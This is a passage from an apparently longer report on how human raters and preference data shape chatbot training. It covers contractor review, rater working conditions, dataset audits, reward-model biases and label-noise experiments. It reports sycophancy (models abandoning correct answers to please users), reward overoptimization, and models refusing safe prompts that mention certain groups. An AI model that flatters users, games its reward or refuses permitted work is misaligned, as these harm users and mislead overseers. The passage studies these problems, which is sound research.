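The reviewers do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's "memories" above the conversation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, this summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. The reviewer then summarizes what the user wanted, critiques several versions of the reply, and rates them from one to seven, according to Cox's report as relayed in IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

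Reviewers mark ChatGPT down for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis, "AI-speak" and talking as if it were human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the rules allow "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

In Coyne's terms, these reviewers work mainly in the extension role. A reviewer who enjoys a chatty, affectionate reply should still give it a low score. This works only if the standard stays the same, but one reviewer told Cox that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. Two reviewers using different versions could follow the rules and still score the same reply differently.

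Project Lily's reviewers judge strangers' conversations, which may help reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. However, Tom's Hardware reports that the reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. They could therefore catch gushing praise but miss a calm, professional reply that agrees with a false belief. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check facts.

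One reviewer said the pay was more than $50 an hour. A firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, handles the payments. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of Cox's findings, adds that this reviewer lives in North America and that the documents do not name the model in training. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the instructions with the model's behaviour.

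OpenAI told 404 Media that a filter removes personal details before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that the filter misses some. When asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have turned on a setting that allows it.

### Raters who use AI

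Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on a wider set of OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. All three contractors he interviewed said that reviewers must not use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost the job for doing so. One called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor admitted to using AI because they "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. This contractor showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

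Some contractors check other contractors' work. A document describing this job bars them from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. The signs of AI use they look for are repetitive words, punctuation such as frequent em dashes, and very fast work. They should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since that would make its use easier to hide.

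Most of these signs appear in written comments, so a rater who lets a chatbot choose the scores but writes the comments personally would show few signs other than speed. A fast worker with a formal style could be wrongly suspected, and would find the accusation hard to contest without knowing the reasons for it. Cox does not report how many raters were dismissed, or how many were dismissed by mistake. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time", but this is one person's impression of a very large workforce.

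If many raters consult the same chatbot, their mistakes are no longer independent. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge usually favoured compliance when human raters were split over whether a model should comply or refuse. Raters who copied such a judge would introduce the same tendency into the preference data. They would also agree with each other more often, so agreement statistics could improve even though the data contained less human judgment.

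Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Mercor sells human judgment, so it has a commercial reason to stress enforcement, but its statement independently confirms the ban. OpenAI gave no detailed reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

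A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output. They said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", although they doubted that their choices made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

The arithmetic supports that doubt if such raters are rare. In the earlier case, 80% of raters prefer the accurate reply and it leads by 1.39 points. If one rater in a hundred always picks the reply they think is worse, the lead falls only to 1.35 points. If one in ten does so, it falls to 1.05, compared with 1.21 if the same tenth chose at random. These figures assume the bad ratings are spread evenly. One saboteur could do more damage on a rare but dangerous topic that only a few people rate, and nobody would notice if each pair had only one rater.

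Cox's articles ask prompt reviewers to contact him, so his sources may be unhappier than their colleagues, or more willing to take risks. 404 Media sells subscriptions and benefits from a striking story. Cox kept the contractors anonymous because they did not have permission to speak to the press, so outsiders cannot question them. The internal documents support the account of the rules, making it much stronger than the account of sabotage, which depends on one person's word.

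### A union survey

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, run between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The advocacy group TechEquity ran the study with the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), which organises people who work on Google's products. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks.

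The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. These firms supply labour to large technology companies. Some rated chatbots, but others rated search results or wrote content, so the percentages describe data work in general rather than RLHF. The median wage was $15 an hour.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How clear are the standards for staying in good standing? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
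| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you lack the training for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity summarise the last row by saying that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks they lack adequate training for. That figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". "Regularly" better describes the 46% who reported this several times a week or more.

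Workers with a grievance had more reason to fill in the questionnaire, and the union recruited through its own circles. The union is also campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic, and the publication ends with demands on employers and lawmakers but includes no replies from the companies. These limitations don't make the answers false, but the percentages apply only to these 160 people, not to raters as a whole. The interviews are more useful for understanding how working conditions could affect a rater's judgment.

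### Five minutes per task

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week. Long or difficult tasks may therefore go to raters who are willing to rush them.

A contractor on Google projects said she checked facts all day with five minutes per task and felt like a "factory worker for knowledge". Another recalled that the person in charge of Google rating projects told staff, "You better get your times down or you won’t have a job". A former rater for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said they had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

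Paying raters for a task's estimated time can pressure them to finish within it. A Telus worker said that someone who takes ten minutes over a five-minute task gets paid for five. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, that rater would earn $7 an hour. Raters can avoid the loss by skimming, but Hosking and colleagues found that workers were less likely to notice errors in assertive answers, and an assertive tone could mislead hurried raters even more.

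The Outlier rater also described "adversarial probing", in which people try to make a model misbehave. Raters earned nothing for a task if they couldn't make the model fail within two hours. This gives them a reason to report a borderline reply as a failure. It also means unsuccessful attempts may never reach the data, and a developer who saw only completed tasks would overestimate how easily the model misbehaves.

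### Judging without the knowledge

A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported almost no training, a required accuracy of 97%, and reference documents that did not cover the range of AI responses raters saw each day. If accuracy means matching a checker's answer, these raters have an incentive to guess what the checker wants. A fact-checker in Florida complained that instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The complaint about revisions matches what the Project Lily reviewer told Cox about shifting guidelines.

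Raters' lack of training can affect safety when they judge medical answers. An evaluator at Cynet, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, said the work included training a model to offer what was in effect a diagnosis and treatment options. In one task, the model's answer included the claim that ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The evaluator called this "completely false". Some clinical trials have found that ginkgo extract reduces the symptoms, so the evaluator may have been too sure. A rater with a few minutes per task has little chance to find and weigh such trials, and could easily accept a false claim or reject a true one.

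Google had encouraged raters who lacked "critical expertise" to pass specialised content to someone better qualified. In late 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite, the company began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical knowledge can still judge whether an answer about a drug is clear and polite. If those judgments count towards the overall score, an answer that gives the wrong dose could score well because it is well written.

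OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for asking an AI model instead of doing their own research, but Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said his managers recommended it. In an interview with the nonprofit More Perfect Union, he said they told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini." Gemini is Google's own model, so raters who do this could end up confirming its mistakes.

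Some of the work is also distressing. In the survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said it offered no mental health support. One Telus worker said the work could leave them lethargic or sick, or force them to stop altogether. These reports support Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's premise that raters are under strain, but not their further claim that strain changes which replies people prefer.

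Fear of losing work may keep raters from reporting such problems. In the survey, 31% had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those received no pay while it lasted. Futurism reported that many of the data workers the reporter Karen Hao interviewed for a More Perfect Union film wanted to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

### Better-paid specialists

Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites Bloomberg interviews according to which some raters for Google's chatbot, then called Bard, earned as little as $14 an hour and worked at high speed. Developers have since hired more specialists. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which Mercor paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert questions, including one about how to test genetic variants in regulatory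 DNA. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost about $200 in pay. OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions from customers.

AI Productivity, a trade website, lists Mercor rates of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a social media marketer. It also reports that Mercor cut pay on a labelling project for Meta from $21 an hour to $16 in late 2025, so low-paid work still exists alongside the specialist jobs. By the site's figures, Mercor pays more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 active contractors, or roughly $50 per contractor. Most of them must work few hours or earn far less than the top rates. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a higher Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day, which would not change that conclusion much.

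A developer that hires specialists may still not get specialist judgments. One scientist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, but that people with and without doctorates did the same work. The former Outlier rater had expertise in business, and a checker without it marked the rater's answers down. Managers discouraged appeals as too much effort and advised raters to raise their average by completing more tasks. A developer that pays for expert evidence and then lets non-experts correct it makes the mistake Coyne calls self-defeat.

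## Audits of preference data

Several developers and universities have published preference data, so anyone can study what raters chose without interviewing them. Auditors look for patterns across thousands of comparisons, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. They usually can't recover a rater's reasons, but a reward model doesn't have those reasons either and learns whatever predicts the choice.

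### Turning votes into readable features

Many earlier audits checked for qualities that researchers had thought of in advance, such as length or flattery. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program to find patterns in seven datasets. HH-RLHF contains the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, and PRISM covers conversations about contentious topics. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors choose between two models' replies. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies. The other three are a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data used to train Tülu 3.

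The method first describes how the two replies in a pair differ, without using the vote. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracting one list from the other gives the difference. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network trained to rebuild its input from a few intermediate numbers, called features. Theirs has 32 features and uses about four for each pair. With so few available, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one reply using emojis when the other doesn't. A positive value means reply A has more of the quality, and a negative value means reply B does.

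Next, a language model reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes how the replies differ. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The team keeps the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass.

Only then does the method use the votes. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

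P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b · z + c · ℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the votes. Including ℓ keeps a taste for worked examples, say, from being confused with a taste for long replies. In Community Alignment, b averages −0.37 for writing in prose instead of lists. One standard deviation more of this feature multiplies a reply's odds of winning by e^(−0.37), or 0.69, so a reply that would have won half the time wins 41% of the time.

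These features achieve 93% of a reward model's advantage over chance in predicting votes on LMArena, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The audit therefore misses most of the signal in HH-RLHF, perhaps because that signal depends on whether a reply suits its particular prompt. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

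Some Community Alignment raters had written down why they chose a reply, which allowed an independent check of the features. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random. The features are therefore related to the reasons people give, but they are still only correlated with raters' choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause those choices.

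### The same quality, opposite votes

Raters in most of the datasets favoured direct, relevant replies and structured formatting. Many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another:

| Quality of the reply | Raters favoured it in | Raters disfavoured it in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
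| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF | LMArena |

Developers often combine several preference datasets for training. If the datasets contain conflicting preferences, a reward model trained on the mixture may average them, or learn to apply each one to prompts that resemble the dataset it came from.

The reversals don't prove that the raters have different tastes, because the datasets also contain different prompts and replies. A joke that works under a Reddit post may be out of place in an answer to a medical question. The method used to produce the replies also limits which preferences a dataset can record. If both replies in every pair refuse, raters can't express a view about refusing. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its replies from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with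 the topic. Community Alignment asked a single model for four replies with diverse values, so its replies differed more in content, such as luxury or budget travel.

A strong preference can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, raters probably objected to unrequested advice rather than to sustainability itself. In one example, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing reply recommended a hosting company that uses renewable energy. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it.

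Individual raters differ within a dataset too. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the team could estimate a separate coefficient for each person. Raters differed most on whether they preferred prose or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% leaned towards prose, and a model trained on the pooled votes will give those people lists as well.

### LMArena's votes against refusals

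On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. Avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for refusal and found that the voter had typically chosen a model that complied with a toxic request over one that declined it.

They then reversed the recorded winner in up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B on the corrected data, and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. Without the correction, the reward model picked the right reply 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from chance. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the right reply 46.2% of the time. This difference is the 37% safety gain reported in the paper. The model's accuracy in other areas, such as mathematics and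 following instructions, did not change significantly.

The reward model's rate of identifying the safer reply rose by 37 percentage points. The team trained no chatbot on the corrected data, so the figure doesn't show how much safer a chatbot would become. The reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The gain is striking, though, because 1,000 labels are a small part of the dataset, which came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes. Random errors would have had a much smaller effect, but these labels were all skewed in the same direction on the same kind of request.

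Whether the original votes were mistakes depends on the raters' role. The paper's four examples are all requests for fiction, most of it sexual or distasteful. One asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Someone who would rather read that story than a refusal has reported a real preference, and in Coyne's terms the vote is good evidence of what LMArena's visitors like. It is a poor guide to a company's safety policy, which nobody asked the visitors to apply. Relabelling replaces their judgment with the developer's. It might also teach a reward model to favour refusing harmless requests, and Movva and colleagues do not report testing for this separately.

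### Inside Anthropic's harmlessness data

HH-RLHF has a different problem. To collect the harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies, without defining harm, and then to say which of two replies was more harmful. The dataset lists the other one as "chosen". For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), the researchers read about 4,200 conversations that ended in a chosen reply and sorted them into three groups:

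| Chosen reply | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produces nonsense, misunderstands, repeats the question or asks for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority |

The raters hadn't necessarily done anything wrong. If one reply explains how to commit a crime and the other is a string of punctuation, the punctuation is less harmful. If both replies are harmful, the rater can only pick the milder one. A comparison between two bad replies is still valid data for a reward model, which learns only the difference between their scores. But many developers also fine-tune a model to imitate the chosen replies, and a model trained that way on this data will imitate harmful or confused answers.

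Only one of the paper's authors read each conversation, so the percentages have no check on whether readers would agree. The categories also fit some conversations badly because the prompts varied so much. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset gives both kinds of prompt equal weight and doesn't record how serious the potential harm was.

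In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which human values the HH-RLHF dataset contains. Five researchers assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 texts from the dataset. Seeking information accounted for 37% of the texts and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights together made up 3%. Once trained, the researchers agreed closely on 200 texts they all coded (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.85).

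Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresent prosocial and democratic values. However, they drew on both chosen and rejected replies, so their percentages measure what the conversations are about rather than what raters rewarded. If a user asks for a recipe and both replies supply one, the text counts towards information seeking, but the rater's choice doesn't show how much they value information. A rare topic can also strongly affect training if raters consistently favour the same kind of reply to it.

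### How much do raters reward agreement?

Auditors have studied sycophancy more than most faults. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly.

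To see whether human preferences might be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 qualities, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were. A logistic regression then used these comparisons to predict which reply the rater chose. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

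With other qualities held equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs and biases. Matching them was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters chose, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single quality changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also offered a more direct choice between a correction of a user's misconception and a well-written reply that endorsed it. People and the preference model behind Claude 2 both tended to prefer the correction, but chose the sycophantic reply in what the paper calls a "non-negligible fraction" of cases. People found it harder to tell the two replies apart when the misconception was more difficult.

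Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid. An AI judge labelled the claims in three datasets and placed each reply on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 replies, the judge's verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

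| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

With ties excluded, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and LMArena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this preference weak and say it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally like it.

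The detailed results are less reassuring for LMArena. Of the claim categories the paper lists for that dataset, invalid moral or interpersonal claims showed the strongest preference for agreement. For these claims, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable. The corresponding gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. LMArena's gap also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas HH-RLHF's fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

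Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that differences in recruitment and instructions partly explain this contrast. LMArena's visitors pick whichever reply they like, while Community Alignment asks people to think about values. Two of Bhattacharjee's co-authors, Milli and Nickel, also helped create Community Alignment, which comes out best. Replies in that dataset came from a single model and were usually equally agreeable, so any preference for or against agreeableness is less likely to show.

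Even a weak preference for agreeable replies can matter, because strong optimisation can turn it into a regular behaviour. But the percentages from these audits can't go directly into the earlier formula for flattery, because the more agreeable reply may also have been better in other ways.

### What reward models pick up

A reward model may not reproduce its raters' preferences exactly, so researchers also test reward models directly. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave to 4,000 replies, and longer replies tended to score higher. Developers have since tried to remove this bias by curating their data.

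In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. To test for length bias, they wrote short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems and paired them with wrong answers. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had been overcorrected for this bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

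All five reward models penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A chatbot trained against such a reward model would be rewarded for sounding certain even when it's wrong, much as it would under the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Similarly, Movva and colleagues found that, in HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points.

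To test reward models for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models sided with the user on 24% to 63% of these questions. The older DeBERTa model did so most often, but one newer model still did so 58% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often score agreement above correction, and this result shows that it happens even on questions the reward model had already got right.

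Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity on hedged answers and on direct ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that corresponds to hedging. Removing the activity along that direction before the model calculated its score reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same technique worked for length bias and for a bias towards answers in certain positions.

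The attempt to reduce sycophancy failed because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. The reward models seem to represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way, so a developer can't remove one without affecting the other.

Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Beigi and colleagues, who found that sycophancy and length bias occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal space. When they trained a model to exploit only one of these biases, the other also increased. A developer who penalises length should therefore retest for sycophancy.

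### From the data to a trained model

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what language models learn from HH-RLHF, whereas Fein and colleagues did not examine what chatbots learn from their five reward models. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three small, older language models, chosen because they lacked extensive safety training that could have confounded the results. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone and another on the full dataset. They then counted how often the models refused unsafe prompts and prompts that only looked unsafe.

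| Model | Refusals of unsafe prompts: helpfulness data only | Full data | Refusals of safe prompts: helpfulness data only | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1% | 44% | 0.1% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1% | 63% | 0.1% | 26% |

Training on the harmlessness data made the models refuse more dangerous requests, even though few of its chosen replies were acceptable refusals. The models also picked up some of the confusion in those replies. GPT-2 trained on the full data used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, sometimes in sentences about not understanding the question. The team identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the outputs counted as refusals in the table may be failures to understand.

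The rate of unnecessary refusals varied with the group mentioned. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". This was partly foreseeable from the audit, which found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness ones. A model can learn from this imbalance to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger, although no rater expressed that view.

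To test this explanation, the researchers removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. Removing the comparisons also left less safety data, so the identity terms may not account for the whole change.

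Sharma and colleagues' training results were harder to predict from the data. They optimised replies against the preference model used for Claude 2, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. The effects on sycophancy were mixed. Best-of-N selection, for example, made feedback more biased towards the user's opinion but made other forms of sycophancy less common. The preference model rewarded both truthfulness and agreement, and the balance between them varied with the task.

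The team also tried best-of-N with a modified version of the preference model, whose input included an added user message asking for truthful answers. This version selected more truthful replies than the ordinary version, so the ordinary version did not always select the most truthful reply available. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic before RLHF, which suggests that pretraining or supervised fine-tuning contributed. An audit of comparisons can identify what the data favour, but researchers have to train models on different judgments to measure how much those judgments change behaviour.

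## Training experiments that vary the judgments

Researchers can measure how a fault in the judgments affects a model by introducing the fault, training a model on the altered judgments and comparing it with one trained without the fault. Most of these experiments use small or old models. Many also use another model in place of human judges, because new human labels for every condition would cost too much.

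### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. They treated the labels from a larger model, trained on human comparisons, as correct and corrupted 5% to 50% of them. They also used the larger model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

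Up to about 30% noise, each extra ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm when 50% were.

The formula for the optimal model predicts a similar shape, with losses that start small and grow. Suppose the starting model gives the better and the worse of two replies equally often, and a share ε of the labels is wrong. The reward gap is then ln((1 − ε)/ε). With β at 0.5, as in this experiment, the trained model's odds of giving the better reply are ((1 − ε)/ε)². It gives that reply 99% of the time at 10% noise, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%.

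Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three kinds of noise in preference labels: uniform flips, flips that were more common in close pairs, and errors in the scores behind the labels. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. But none favoured a quality such as length or flattery, so the result doesn't show that systematic errors do no more harm than random ones. A stronger KL penalty did not help, but discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

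Results elsewhere vary with the task and the measure. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell from 63.6% to 55.2% when 40% of labels were flipped. Guessing scores 50%, so the model lost about three fifths of its advantage over chance.

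In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They describe the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise. However, these percentages are relative to peak accuracy, so a reward model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would be right only about 55% of the time.

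The flips also pushed the reward models' predicted probabilities towards one half, as the theory of random error predicts, which made the models less overconfident. On one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The differences between responses' scores also shrank, which weakens the guidance a chatbot gets from the scores, but accuracy doesn't measure this change.

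Real labelling mistakes are rarely spread evenly across examples. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on features of the example, such as length. Ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly as flips increased. A method that estimated each label's chance of being wrong did better, and its estimates were close to the true rates. The researchers could check this because they had created the flips themselves, but a developer with real labels doesn't know which ones are wrong. The correction in *Provably Robust DPO* has a similar limitation, because it assumes the developer knows the overall flip rate.

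*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and measured win rate and attack success rate, which is how often harmful prompts get an unsafe answer. Every training method did worse as the flip rate rose, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flipped labels. The paper's own method, which limits how much suspicious labels can influence each update, performed best at every flip rate.

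Researchers have also tried removing errors instead of adding them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of summary comparisons. A model trained with DPO on the original labels beat the starting model only 51.0% of the time on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on summaries. Training after the reversals gave larger gains on both. The researchers infer that they corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but some of the labels they reversed may have reflected unusual tastes rather than mistakes. Movva and colleagues' relabelling of LMArena votes had the same ambiguity.

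### Overoptimization without rater error

Even perfectly consistent labels can lead to a bad result if training continues for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

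The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score closely followed these curves:

Best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b, fitted separately for each method, describe how much early optimisation helps and how fast the benefit fades. The best stopping point, where the slope is zero, is d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N loses its entire gain at twice the distance of its best stopping point, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own. The team chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction with N up to 60,000.

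Larger reward models and more comparisons generally produced better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes barely beat chance. The size of the language model had little effect on when the gold score peaked. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

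This decline occurred because the small reward models were imperfect copies of the gold model. Careless rating did not contribute, since the gold model's judgments were always consistent. A developer with ideal raters would therefore still have to limit optimisation.

Simple random error in the reward model's scores would not explain the decline either. If each score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error averaging zero, then

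expected true score = average + (observed score − average) · V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. The true score rises more slowly than the observed one but never falls. A falling gold score means that the errors had some other pattern, such as being especially large on the unusual answers that training favours.

DPO has no separate reward model but shows the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

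The gold score is only a model's prediction of what raters like. If raters reward confident mistakes, the gold model may also score them highly, and they would then count as improvements in the experiment. Detecting them requires human raters and questions with known answers.

### Three minutes to check an answer

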